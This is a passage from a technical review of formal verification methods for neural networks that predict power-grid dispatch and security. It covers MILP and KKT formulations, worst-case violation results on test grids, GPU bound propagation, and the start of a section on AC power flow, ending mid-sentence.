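Under the DC equations, a certificate can also cover true security. *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier that provably never labels an unsafe point safe. The classifier's input x is the net power that each bus feeds into the grid. Every line limit after every outage is then a linear inequality aⱼᵀx ≤ bⱼ, and the true safe region is the set of points that satisfy all of these inequalities.

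Their network has a single output f(x) and labels a point safe if f(x) ≤ 0. The weights between hidden layers can't be negative, which makes f a convex function and the region labelled safe a convex set. For each limit j, one can therefore compute

zⱼ = the maximum of aⱼᵀx over all x with f(x) ≤ 0

by convex optimisation, without any branching. The classifier is reliable exactly when zⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every j.

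If the classifier's safe region extends past a limit, shrinking the region corrects this. Let r be the largest of the ratios zⱼ/bⱼ, and replace f(x) by f(rx). If the largest violation is 10%, for example, then r = 1.1. Any point x that the new classifier labels safe has f(rx) ≤ 0, so aⱼᵀ(rx) ≤ zⱼ ≤ r·bⱼ, and dividing by r gives aⱼᵀx ≤ bⱼ. This requires every bⱼ to be positive, which means that a grid with no power flowing is within its limits.

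Shrinking the region that a trained network labels safe could make the network far too cautious. In a test by Christianson and colleagues with 26 inputs, r = 1.1 reduces the region's volume by a factor of about 12. They therefore apply the scaling during training, so that the network learns a region that closely fits the true safe region after shrinking.

Christianson and colleagues tested the method on a 39-bus grid with the loss of up to two lines, which left 3,613 inequalities after they removed redundant ones. The classifiers missed no unsafe points, as the proof guarantees, and gave false alarms for 2 to 5% of the safe ones. They were 10 to 20 times faster than checking every inequality. Ordinary networks gave fewer false alarms, between 0.5 and 1%, but labelled 1 to 3% of the unsafe points safe. The guarantee doesn't cover outages that split the grid in two or that broke a limit in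 more than 90% of the samples, because the researchers set these aside for separate treatment.

One could run the same check on an ordinary ReLU classifier by solving a MILP for each inequality, maximising aⱼᵀx − bⱼ over all inputs labelled safe. If no maximum were positive, this would prove that every input labelled safe satisfies the grid's limits, but a network that labels 1% of unsafe points safe would fail. The convex network passes by construction, but its safe region can fit the true one closely only if the true one is also convex, which holds for line limits under the DC equations but not in general under the AC equations.

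## Worst-case errors of networks that predict DC optimal power flow

An OPF proxy predicts a dispatch, so its errors can be measured in megawatts or dollars, unlike those of a security classifier, which only labels a given dispatch. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) computed the largest possible errors of networks that predict DC-OPF solutions. They searched the grid's whole load range, whereas Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis had mostly examined boxes around single operating points.

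### The networks and the load range

The network takes the demand at every load as input and predicts the power level of every generator except the slack generator, which makes up the difference.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues used seven standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Each load varied independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They did not go above 100% because DC-OPF often has no solution there. For each grid, they drew 100,000 combinations of loads, solved the DC-OPF problem for each combination, and used 80% of the results for training and 20% for testing. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 80% of the weights set to zero to make verification faster. They trained five networks for each grid and averaged the results.

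These networks are accurate by the usual measure. On every grid, the mean error in a generator's output on the test set was below 1% of that generator's range.

### Three measures of error

Write p̂ for the predicted dispatch and p for the optimal one, with a subscript i for each generator. The first measure is the worst-case violation of the grid's limits. For generators it is the largest value, over all generators and all demands in the input domain, of

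ν_gen = max(p̂ᵢ − pᵢᵐᵃˣ, pᵢᵐⁱⁿ − p̂ᵢ, 0).

For lines it is the largest value of

ν_line = max(|Fⱼ| − Fⱼᵐᵃˣ, 0),

where Fⱼ is the flow on line j that results from the demands and the predicted generation.

The second measure is the distance from the optimal dispatch, as a share of each generator's range:

ν_dist = |p̂ᵢ − pᵢ| / (pᵢᵐᵃˣ − pᵢᵐⁱⁿ).

The third is the excess cost,

ν_cost = c₁(p̂₁ − p₁) + c₂(p̂₂ − p₂) + …,

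where cᵢ is the cost of a megawatt-hour from generator i. Venzke, Qu and colleagues report it as a percentage of the generation cost when every load is at its maximum.

A grid with two generators and one load shows how the measures differ. Each generator can produce 0 to 100 MW. Generator 1 costs $10 per megawatt-hour and generator 2 costs $30. The load d varies between 60 and 140 MW, and the lines have no limits. The cheapest plan is to use generator 1 alone up to 100 MW and cover the rest with generator 2, whose output is then p₂ = max(d − 100, 0).

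Suppose a network predicts only half of what generator 2 should produce, p̂₂ = 0.5 · max(d − 100, 0), and generator 1 is at the slack bus. At d = 140, the network assigns 20 MW to generator 2, which leaves 120 MW to generator 1. The violation is 20 MW and the distance is 20%. The predicted dispatch costs $1,800 an hour and the optimal one costs $2,200, so the excess cost is −$400. The predicted dispatch is cheaper because it breaks a limit, so a low excess cost is reassuring only if the violations are also small. On the 300-bus grid, the excess cost averaged −0.02% over the test set.

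### One optimisation problem or two

Finding the worst violation takes a single MILP, which encodes each ReLU with Tjeng and colleagues' four inequalities. The load range is a box, and the slack generator's output and the DC line flows are linear in the demands and the predicted generation. Extra binary variables encode the maximum over all the limits. If the solver closes the optimality gap, it returns the largest violation in the load range and a demand that causes it.

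The distance and the excess cost also depend on the optimal dispatch p, which changes with the demand. If the MILP required only that p meet the demand within the grid's limits, the solver could choose a suboptimal p far from the network's prediction and overstate the error. In the example, the network predicts the optimal dispatch at d = 100, with generator 1 at 100 MW and generator 2 at zero. The solver could set p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 100, which also meets the demand, and report a distance of 100%.

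The MILP must therefore constrain p to be the solution of the DC-OPF problem for the same demand. This makes it a bilevel problem, which has another optimisation problem among its constraints. General MILP solvers do not accept problems in that form.

### Replacing the inner problem by its optimality conditions

Venzke, Qu and colleagues replace the inner problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Because DC-OPF is a linear program, a dispatch is optimal exactly when it satisfies these equations and inequalities. The conditions include a multiplier for each limit, equal to the amount the hourly cost would fall if that limit were one megawatt looser.

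In the example, the limits that matter are p₁ ≤ 100, with multiplier μ₁, and p₂ ≥ 0, with multiplier μ₂. Let λ be the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour. Besides the limits themselves and the power balance, the conditions are μ₁ ≥ 0, μ₂ ≥ 0 and

10 + μ₁ = λ and 30 − μ₂ = λ

μ₁(100 − p₁) = 0 and μ₂p₂ = 0.

At d = 80, generator 1 can't be at its limit of 100 MW, so μ₁ = 0 and λ = 10. Then μ₂ = 20, so p₂ = 0. At d = 120, generator 2 has to run, so μ₂ = 0 and λ = 30. Then μ₁ = 20, so generator 1 is at its limit. In both cases, only the optimal dispatch satisfies the conditions.

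The equations in the last line, called complementary slackness conditions, multiply two variables, so they are not linear. But each simply requires one of two things to be zero, and a 0/1 variable r can represent that choice:

μ₁ ≤ M·r and 100 − p₁ ≤ M(1 − r),

where M is a large constant. If r = 0, the multiplier is zero. If r = 1, generator 1 is at its limit. This is the big-M method again, applied to the grid's limits instead of the neurons.

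Every limit needs its own 0/1 variable, so each generator and each line needs two. The 118-bus grid has 19 generators and 186 lines, so the conditions add 410 such variables to a network with 150 ReLUs. On the 300-bus grid they add 936. The solver can eliminate some of them before it starts, but the grid probably adds more difficulty than the neural network does.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* that the worst-case excess cost can be computed without the KKT conditions. Maximising the cost of p̂ minus the cost of p already makes p as cheap as possible, so it is enough to require that p obey the limits. In their 118-bus tests, this reduced the number of 0/1 variables from 218 to 100 after the solver's simplifications. The argument does not work for the distance, because maximising it favours a p far from the prediction,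 whether or not that p is optimal.

### How much the data understate the worst case

The table compares the largest violation among all 100,000 samples, including the training data, with the worst case from the MILP. All violations are in megawatts.

| Grid | Maximum total load | Generator, largest in data | Generator, worst case | Line, largest in data | Line, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
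| 9 buses | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 buses | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 buses | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 9-bus grid, the samples come close to the true worst case because the grid has only three loads, and 100,000 points cover a three-dimensional box well. On the 118-bus grid, which has 99 loads, the worst line violation is 510.8 MW, about 33 times the largest in the data, and the worst generator violation equals 23.5% of the maximum total load. On the 300-bus grid, the worst generator violation is 3,658.5 MW, compared with at most 474.5 MW in the data.

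For the 57-bus grid, the MILP proves that no demand in the range leads to a line violation. The samples contain no violations either, so the line limits on this grid may be loose.

Many of the worst errors occur at or next to the slack bus. In 18 of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation was at the slack generator, and in 24 the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to the slack bus. The slack generator absorbs the sum of all the other generators' errors. If the predictions for the other 56 generators on the 300-bus grid were each 10 MW too low, an error that would look small for any one generator, the slack generator would have to produce 560 MW more.

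On a laptop, tightening the neurons' bounds took 3.4 minutes on average, and solving both violation problems took another 1.4 minutes.

The gap between the data and the worst case is just as wide for the distance. The largest distance was 0.5% in the data and 18.6% in the worst case on the 57-bus grid, and 35.0% and 265.7% on the 118-bus grid. The optimal dispatch always lies within a generator's range, so a distance above 100% means the predicted output is outside that range. The worst excess cost was modest, between 1.6% and 3.8% on the five grids for which the solver finished.

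Solving the distance and cost problems took 0.3 minutes on average for the four smallest grids and 25.6 minutes for the 118-bus grid. For the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the solver had not closed the optimality gap after three hours, and Venzke, Qu and colleagues do not report the upper bounds it reached.

### Smaller networks and training on the optimality conditions

A year later, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) used the same measures and load range in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, but with smaller networks of three layers of 20 neurons. They were able to report the two missing measures for the 162-bus grid, and the results were poor. An ordinarily trained network had a worst-case distance of 788% and a worst-case excess cost of 58%.

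They also added a penalty to the training loss for breaking the KKT conditions, computed partly on 50,000 extra demands for which nobody had solved the DC-OPF problem. On the 162-bus grid, the penalty reduced the worst generator violation from 1,725 to 696 MW and the worst line violation from 1,224 to 475 MW. The worst excess cost rose from 58% to 69%, although the paper's text describes it as improved on all three grids.

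On the 118-bus grid, the penalty cut the worst-case generator violation from 572 to 209 MW, but the average violation on the test set rose from 0.66 to 3.01 MW. An engineer who chose the network with the lower test average would have picked the one with the larger worst-case violation. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis selected the penalty weights that gave the smallest worst-case generator violation, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

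### Why the worst cases lie at the edge of the load range

Venzke, Qu and colleagues found that the worst errors occurred for demands at the boundary of the load range. Without changing the networks, they then recomputed the worst cases over smaller ranges, raising the lower limit and reducing the upper limit by the same amount. With every load between 68% and 92% of its maximum, all the worst-case measures on the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell below 20% of their original values.

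Sampling the loads independently probably explains much of this, because high and low values tend to cancel out. For 99 loads of equal size, each between 60% and 100% of its maximum, total demand averages 80% of its maximum with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points. Almost all of 100,000 samples would have a total between 75% and 85%. Real loads differ in size, which widens the spread somewhat, but the corners where every load is at 60% or every load is at 100% remain far from any sample. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *PGLearn*, show the same effect on a 1,354-bus grid and conclude that a model trained on such data can be expected to work only over a small range of total demand.

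Outside the sampled region, a ReLU network extends the linear patterns it has learned, while the slope of the optimal dispatch changes whenever another generator or line reaches its limit. In the two-generator example, a network trained only on demands below 100 MW would learn to keep generator 2 off. At 140 MW, it would assign the whole load to generator 1, which can supply only 100 MW.

By this explanation, large errors are likely at the edge, but the largest error could still be in the interior, because the error is a piecewise linear function of the demand and such functions can peak there.

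Venzke, Qu and colleagues conclude that one should train a network on a wider load range than the one it will operate in. The network then has samples on both sides of its operating range and needs to extrapolate less. This is plausible, but their experiment tests it only indirectly. A worst case can never increase when the domain shrinks, so part of the improvement would have occurred anyway. A direct test would compare their networks with ones trained only on loads between 68% and 92%.

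The training range can also be widened only so far. Guaranteeing performance between 60% and 100% with the same proportions would require training from about 47% to 113%. Above 100%, the DC-OPF problem often has no solution, so the network would have few correct answers to learn from in that range. The method is therefore hardest to apply at the highest loads, where a grid has the least room for error.

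Klamkin and colleagues instead multiply all the loads by one random factor and then add separate noise to each, which produces many samples with high or low total demand. This would probably help at the corners where all the loads are high or all are low. Some other corners may not matter, because they combine loads at 60% with neighbouring loads at 100% in patterns that never occur. An operator can exclude these by adding linear constraints on the demands to the MILP, much as the power balance excluded impossible points for the 9-bus classifier.

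### What "exact" leaves open

Venzke, Qu and colleagues call their guarantees exact because the solver closed the optimality gap. The guarantees are exact for the MILP they solved, but that MILP may not represent the network over the whole load range. To reduce the number of 0/1 variables, they fixed the state of every neuron that was always active (17.1% of neurons on average) or always inactive (39.4%) across the training and test samples.

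They attribute the idea to Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. But Xiao and colleagues call a neuron stable only if it keeps its state for every allowed input, which no number of samples can establish. The verifier establishes it from computed bounds.

In the earlier example of a grid with 99 equal loads, a neuron that becomes active only when total demand exceeds 90% of its maximum would almost certainly be inactive on all 100,000 samples. If the verifier then sets the neuron's 0/1 variable to zero, the encoding requires the neuron's input to be zero or less, so the search excludes every total demand above 90% of the maximum. The worst errors tend to lie at the edge of the load range, where neurons are also most likely to switch from the state they had on the samples.

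The effect on the results depends on what they claim. If the search leaves out some demands, any violation it finds is still one that the real network commits. The 510.8 MW on the 118-bus grid could then be too low but not too high, and the conclusion that samples badly understate the worst case still holds. The 57-bus certificate is more vulnerable, because a single excluded demand with an overloaded line would disprove it. (If the verifier instead replaced a fixed neuron's output by zero without restricting its input, the search would cover every demand but for a slightly different network, and the figures could be wrong in either direction.)

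All the fixed neurons may be stable. Venzke, Qu and colleagues also computed bounds for the neurons with linear programs and MILPs, and these bounds may have proved that many of the fixed neurons are stable. However, the researchers report the percentages only as patterns in the data and do not mention a proof for the whole load range.

Proving that the fixed neurons are stable would be straightforward. The verifier can bound each one's input over the whole load range, without using the data to assume the state of any other neuron, and restore the 0/1 variable of any neuron that the bounds do not show to be stable. This means checking about 85 of the 150 neurons in each network.

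Another solution is to change the network itself, as Xiao and colleagues do in a separate step called ReLU pruning, which also relies on training data. If a neuron is active for fewer than 10% of the training images, they replace its output with zero, and if it is inactive for fewer than 10%, they remove the ReLU and pass its input straight through. On a digit classifier, this lowered test accuracy from 98.99% to 98.94% and raised the share of images proved robust from 89.13% to 91.58%. The engineer deploys the same pruned network that the verifier checks, so the proof doesn't depend on the data.

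The distance and cost results can also be wrong if the constant M is smaller than a multiplier that can occur, because the MILP then excludes demands that it should cover. In the two-generator example, the conditions imply that μ₁ + μ₂ = 20. If the MILP limits each multiplier to 15, neither can be zero, so generator 1 must be at 100 MW and generator 2 at zero, which is possible only at d = 100. The network is correct at that demand, so the MILP gives a worst-case distance of zero instead of 20%.

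Venzke, Qu and colleagues set every M to 100,000 and checked afterwards that none of them had restricted the solution. This check would not detect the error in the example, because the solver could return μ₁ = μ₂ = 10, well below 15. Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, warned that power engineers often rely on this check. In their counterexample, a solution with a value of 1 passes the check, although the true maximum is 102.

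A value of 100,000 is far above ordinary generation costs per megawatt-hour, so it is probably large enough here. But a line's multiplier can be many times the difference in cost between two generators if moving power from one to the other barely changes the flow on that line. A much larger M isn't a safe default either, since very large constants can make the solver's arithmetic unreliable. *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations* (2023) cites a proof that checking whether a given M is valid is co-NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. It also shows that one can efficiently compute a value that is certain to be large enough, though it may be much larger than necessary.

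## Faster and larger verification of DC power flow models

The solver used by Venzke, Qu and colleagues could not finish the distance and cost problems for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids within three hours, although each neural network had only 150 ReLUs. Real transmission grids have thousands of buses. Since then, some researchers have used a GPU verifier, and others have given the MILP solver better starting information. A third option is to settle for a bound that takes seconds to compute.

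### Turning many limits into one output

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Su and Zhao used for their stability classifier, expects a network, a box of inputs and a condition on the output. An OPF proxy has to respect hundreds of limits at once, and checking them one at a time would repeat much of the same search. Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023), in *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, combine all the limits into a single output.

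A margin is the room left below a limit. A generator with a maximum of 100 MW and a predicted output of 88 MW has a margin of 12 MW. A line with flow F and limit Fᵐᵃˣ has two margins, Fᵐᵃˣ − F and Fᵐᵃˣ + F, because power can flow in either direction. Under the DC equations, all the margins are linear in the demands and the predicted dispatch, so an extra linear layer can compute them. The neural network's predictions satisfy every limit exactly when the smallest margin is never negative.

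A MILP can pick out the smallest margin with a 0/1 variable for each limit, but α,β-CROWN does not accept such variables. Chevalier and colleagues instead use the identity

min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0).

The last term is a ReLU, so a small network layer can compare margins in pairs and pass on the smaller of each pair. With margins of 12, 30, 7 and 25, the first such layer passes on 12 and 7, and the second computes 12 − max(12 − 7, 0) = 7. If the number of margins is odd, one moves on to the next layer unchanged. Each comparison uses one ReLU and removes one margin, so n margins need n − 1 extra ReLUs.

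This is exact, but it doesn't make the problem simpler in principle, because the MILP needs about as many extra 0/1 variables. It does let a GPU verifier work on the problem, and one search now covers every limit.

### Where the hundredfold speed-up comes from

Chevalier and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 100 times over Gurobi. They measured it on a network with ten layers and 1,000 ReLUs, trained on DC-OPF solutions for a 300-bus grid. They checked whether any of 68 generators could exceed its upper limit when each load varied independently by up to 25% in either direction. They repeated the check with the limits scaled from 80% to 120% of their nominal values.

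| Generator limits (% of nominal) | Answer | Gurobi (s) | α,β-CROWN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Violation | 43 | 6.0 |
| 90 | Violation | 37 | 5.6 |
| 100 | Violation | 35 | 5.7 |
| 110 | Violation | 39 | 5.6 |
| 120 | No violation | Unfinished after 3,600 | 18.0 |

The hundredfold speedup comes only from the last row. A single counterexample answers each of the other four queries, and α,β-CROWN was six to seven times faster on those. Only the last query requires a proof. α,β-CROWN was at least 200 times faster on it, but the exact ratio is unknown because Gurobi reached its one-hour limit.

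α,β-CROWN had an NVIDIA A100 GPU, while Gurobi ran on a Xeon processor. Chevalier and colleagues also mention no tightening of the neurons' bounds for Gurobi. On image classifiers, Gurobi did far better once it had α-CROWN's bounds, so part of the difference here may come from the formulation and not from the GPU.

The queries give exact yes-or-no answers, but not the size of the worst violation. The network exceeds 110% of some generator's limit but never exceeds 120% of any, so the worst violation is between 10% and 20% of a generator's limit. Further queries would narrow that range.

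The query also does not require the predicted outputs to add up to the demand. It therefore leaves out the imbalance that a slack generator would have to absorb, where Venzke, Qu and colleagues found many of their worst violations. One could include it with little extra computation by adding a margin for the slack generator, because that generator's output is linear in the demands and predictions.

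### Moving the grid's constraints into the objective

N-1 security is harder to fit into this form. Flows after an outage are still linear in the demands and the dispatch, so each line limit after each outage could have its own margin. But the 118-bus grid has 186 lines and would need almost 69,000 margins. Chevalier and colleagues instead treat the bus angles, the line flows and a 0/1 status for each line as variables, linked by the DC power balance and the line equations. α,β-CROWN could not include such constraints.

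Their solution extends the multipliers that β-CROWN uses for splits. Let x be the demands, y = f(x) the network's output and z the grid variables. The problem is to

minimise cᵀz, subject to y = f(x), Ay = z and Bz ≤ h.

They multiply the last two constraints by dual variables λ and μ and add them to the objective:

cᵀz + λᵀ(Ay − z) + μᵀ(Bz − h), with μ ≥ 0.

For any state that satisfies the constraints, the first added term is zero and the second is zero or negative. Minimising the whole expression over plain ranges for x and z therefore gives a valid lower bound for every λ and every μ ≥ 0. Gradient steps then tighten the bound, as in β-CROWN.

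For example, suppose a town's demand d is between 60 and 100 MW and a neural network assigns half of it to a local generator. A line with a limit of 60 MW imports the rest, f, so the constraint is f = 0.5d and the margin is 60 − f. If the verifier uses only the range −100 to 100 MW for f, its lower bound on the margin is −40. Adding λ(f − 0.5d) with λ = 1 turns the margin into 60 − 0.5d, which is at least 10, the exact minimum. With λ = 0.5, the lower bound is −15, which is valid but too loose to prove that the line stays within its limit.

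The ranges for the grid variables must be chosen carefully. If f could range from −1,000 to 1,000, the bound with λ = 0.5 would drop to −465, and reaching a useful value would take more gradient steps. A range that is too narrow is worse, because it can invalidate the proof by excluding states that occur.

Chevalier and colleagues state that moving the constraints into the objective loses nothing. That is true of linear programs but not of ReLU networks in general. For example, two ReLUs can compute |x|, so the task could be to minimise −|x| over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 subject to x = 0. The answer is 0, but the minimum of −|x| + λx is −1 − |λ|, so the best available bound is −1. This is still a valid lower bound, and splitting the range of x at zero closes the gap.

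Chevalier and colleagues tested this part on a grid with four buses and a network with four ReLUs, and only on the relaxation at the root of the search tree. The gradient steps converged to the value that Gurobi found for the same relaxation. With the four tightest line limits, the relaxation was too loose to prove the network safe, although solving the full MILP showed that it was. They did not build the constraints into α,β-CROWN, so the hundredfold speed-up does not apply to N-1 security.

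*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends this work with a GPU solver that uses such constraints throughout a branch-and-bound search. The solver computes linear bounds on the objective and on every constraint for thousands of boxes at a time, then combines them with multipliers. If some combination of the constraints cannot hold anywhere in a box, it discards the box.

Zhou and colleagues give an example of why splitting alone isn't enough. If the task is to minimise x between 0 and 1 subject to x ≥ 0.5, a bound computed without the constraint is 0 for any box that contains 0, however small. GEAR solved 421 of 505 nonlinear test problems within three minutes each, compared with 401 for Gurobi. But it accepts only continuous variables, which rules out the 0/1 line statuses. Its bound for each box is also looser than a full linear program's. Zhou and colleagues expect it to help most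 on highly nonlinear problems of low or moderate dimension, not on large structured models, and an N-1 problem for a big grid is closer to a large structured model.

### Helping the MILP solver on larger grids

Chen and colleagues consider a MILP solver the only existing tool for verifying the cost of an OPF proxy's dispatch, because it accepts any linear constraint. In *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024), Nellikkath, Tanneau and colleagues keep the MILP and speed it up with neural network methods. They apply it to grids with 300 to 2,869 buses. They compute only worst-case violations, so their MILP has no inner optimisation problem.

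α,β-CROWN supplies bounds on each neuron's input, which become the big-M constants in the ReLU encoding. A gradient search also looks for a demand with a large violation, and the solver starts from the one it finds. This lets it discard more branches early.

Both aids preserve the guarantee because the starting point is a real demand and the neuron bounds hold over the whole input domain, unlike activity patterns observed in samples. The solver finds the exact worst case if it closes the optimality gap, and otherwise gives only a bound. Bound propagation can run on a GPU, but the MILP search needed to close the gap runs on CPUs.

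The source of the bounds makes a large difference. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) compared several sources on digit classifiers with an average of 756 ReLUs.

| Source of the bounds | Unstable neurons | Average width of a neuron's range |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 634 | 2,028 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 |
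| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 |
| MILPs over a few earlier layers | 102 | 12.4 |

Switching from intervals to α-CROWN removes more than half of the 0/1 variables. The MILPs remove many more because they use the exact ReLUs, while α-CROWN can do no better than the triangle relaxation. But the MILPs need a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues used 512 processor threads and allowed up to 30 seconds for each bound. In theory, including all the earlier layers should give tighter bounds, but the smaller problems did slightly better, probably because more of them finished in time.

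### The cost of an exact answer about cost

Verifying how much more a predicted dispatch costs than the optimal one again involves the inner optimisation problem. Chen and colleagues' compact formulation, which drops the KKT conditions, reduces the number of binary variables from 861 to 325 on a 300-bus grid and from 7,281 to 1,353 on a 1,354-bus grid.

To repair its predictions, their proxy first clips each output to the generator's range and then shifts all outputs by the same amount, within those ranges, until their total matches the demand. If the demand is 140 MW and the clipped predictions are 90 and 60 MW, the shift is −5 MW and the dispatch is 85 and 55 MW. Both steps are piecewise linear, so the MILP can include them. The generators' limits hold by construction, while line overloads add a penalty to the cost.

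In the tests, all loads rise or fall together by up to a chosen percentage, and each load also varies by up to 5% on its own. Gurobi ran on 16 processor threads with a six-hour time limit. On the 300-bus grid with a common variation of 2%, the compact formulation took seven minutes and the KKT version took 22 minutes. At 5%, the compact formulation took nearly three hours and the KKT version nearly five. At 10%, neither finished within the time limit.

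The remaining intervals are wide. With a common variation of 20% on the 300-bus grid, the worst excess cost found was $0.58 million and the proved bound was $9.29 million. On the 1,354-bus grid, the solver did not finish even with no common variation, and the worst case could be anywhere from $0.38 million to $26 million. These bounds are valid but too loose to be of much use to an operator.

Gurobi also had trouble finding bad cases. For the 5% demand range, it proved that the worst excess cost on the 300-bus grid is $651,163. The 10% range includes all the same demands, but in six hours Gurobi found nothing worse than about $597,000. Starting from the worst demand in the 5% range would have given $651,163 immediately.

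Chen and colleagues find starting points with a gradient search, which requires knowing how the optimal cost changes with demand. Solving a DC-OPF problem at every step would take too long, so they approximate the optimal cost with tangents. Because the optimal cost is a convex function of demand, each solved problem gives a tangent that never rises above it, and the highest of many tangents approximates it well. In the two-generator example from the previous section, two tangents give the optimal cost exactly, as the larger of 10d and 30d − 2,000. For the real grids, they used tangents from 50,000 solved problems.

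At 1% on the 300-bus grid, the gradient search came within 0.4% of the true worst case in seven seconds, while Gurobi needed 115 seconds to find a case as bad. On the 1,354-bus grid at 20%, starting the solver from the gradient search's result raised the worst case found from $360,000 to $579,000. But on the 118-bus grid at 20%, the gradient search found an excess cost of only $6,049 when the true maximum was $69,109, so it can't replace the proof.

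The inner problem can be dropped for the excess cost but not for distances. Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, studies the largest possible distance between a prediction and the nearest dispatch that satisfies the grid's limits. Tekeler uses duality to turn the two-level problem into a single, non-convex one and adds bounds from a CROWN verifier. Gurobi solved it exactly for grids with 3 and 14 buses, but at 37 buses the smallest remaining gap was 55%.

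### Bounding the grid problem itself

Bound propagation also works on computations other than neural networks. Ladner and colleagues note that α,β-CROWN's library accepts general computation graphs, in which each node applies a simple operation to the results of earlier nodes. In November 2025, researchers used the library to bound security-constrained DC-OPF directly, on problems modelled on a grid optimisation competition run by ARPA-E, a US energy research agency.

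The objective in these problems is to maximise welfare, which is the value of the electricity consumed minus the cost of generation and penalties for unbalanced power and overloaded lines. The overload on a line is max(|F| − Fᵐᵃˣ, 0), calculated for the intact grid and after each outage. Because overloads are calculated from generation and consumption, the only remaining constraints are the ranges of those inputs, and plain interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on welfare.

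Suppose a consumer can use up to 100 MW and values it at $1,000 per megawatt-hour, and a generator can supply up to 120 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour. Welfare is highest, at $98,000 an hour, when the generator supplies 100 MW and the consumer uses all of it. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of $100,000, only 2% too high, because it combines full consumption with no generation and no penalty, which is impossible. If the consumer valued electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour, the true maximum would be $3,000 and the bound $5,000, or 67% too high. The method should therefore work best when generation costs are small compared with the value of consumption.

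The researchers tested 275 instances. For every grid size up to 617 buses, the average gap between the bound and the optimum was less than 4%, although one 617-bus instance had a gap of 22.6%. The tightness of the bounds on larger grids is unknown because Gurobi ran into memory limits, so there is no optimum to compare them with.

On an NVIDIA H200 GPU, computing the bounds for the 617-bus grid took on average about 1/15,000 of the time Gurobi needed on a CPU. For an 8,316-bus grid with 6,289 contingencies, the bounds took an average of 24 seconds per time period. The comparison with Gurobi overstates the interval method's advantage, since Gurobi returns an optimal dispatch and the interval method returns only an upper bound on welfare. The bound is still useful for screening, because if it is negative, no choice of generation and consumption within the ranges can give positive welfare, and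 the full problem doesn't need to be solved. The bound was negative in at least one time period for each of the 25 instances of a 2,000-bus grid.

### Checking each prediction as it is made

An operator also needs a bound on the optimum to judge a single prediction. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, object that verifying a proxy in advance takes a lot of computation and gives overly pessimistic conclusions. A proxy can have an average excess cost below 1% and a worst case above 100%, so screening by the worst case would reject networks that are nearly always right. Klamkin et al. instead propose certifying each dispatch when the network produces it.

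They train one network to predict a dispatch, whose cost is an upper bound on the optimal cost, and another to predict a solution to the dual problem, whose value is a lower bound. If the two bounds are close enough, the operator can accept the dispatch. Otherwise a conventional solver takes over.

In the two-generator example, the optimal cost at a demand of 120 MW is $1,600 an hour. Suppose the first network predicts 99 and 21 MW, which costs $1,620. If the second network predicts the best dual solution, the lower bound is $1,600, which proves that the excess is at most 1.25%. A poorer dual prediction might give a bound of $1,560 and a gap of 3.8%. With a tolerance of 2%, the solver would then run even though the predicted dispatch was already within the tolerance. A bad dual prediction can waste time this way, but it can't cause the operator to accept a dispatch outside the tolerance.

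On a 9,241-bus model of the European grid, this combination was up to 925 times faster than a parallel simplex solver at a tolerance of 1% and more than 1,000 times faster at 2%. The certificate is a bound for a single demand and does not carry over to others. It also applies to total cost, including penalties for overloaded lines, so a small overload can pass if its penalty fits within the tolerance.

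This approach guarantees the quality of each answer but not how long it takes to compute. If unusual conditions make many predictions fail together, the operator has to wait for the conventional solver. A worst-case proof over the whole input domain, where computationally feasible, would rule that out in advance.

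## Verification against the AC power flow equations

A ReLU network combined with the DC power flow equations forms a MILP. In the AC equations, power is a quadratic function of voltage, so the combined problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which can remain non-convex even after the solver has fixed every binary variable.

### Power as a quadratic function of voltage

Rectangular coordinates remove the sines and cosines from the AC equations by describing the voltage at bus n with two numbers, rₙ = |Vₙ| cos θₙ and sₙ = |Vₙ| sin θₙ. The active power that bus n feeds into the grid is then

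pₙ = Σₖ [rₙ(Gₙₖrₖ − Bₙₖsₖ) + sₙ(Gₙₖsₖ + Bₙₖrₖ)],

where the sum runs over bus n and its neighbours, and G and B are electrical constants of the grid. This form is exact, and every term is a constant times the product of two voltage components. For a line from bus 1 to bus 2 with reactance x and no resistance, the flow is (s₁r₂ − r₁s₂)/x.

A small direct-current circuit shows why such products are difficult. A source at 1 volt supplies a load through a wire with a resistance of 1 ohm. If the voltage at the load is v, the current is 1 − v, and the load receives the power

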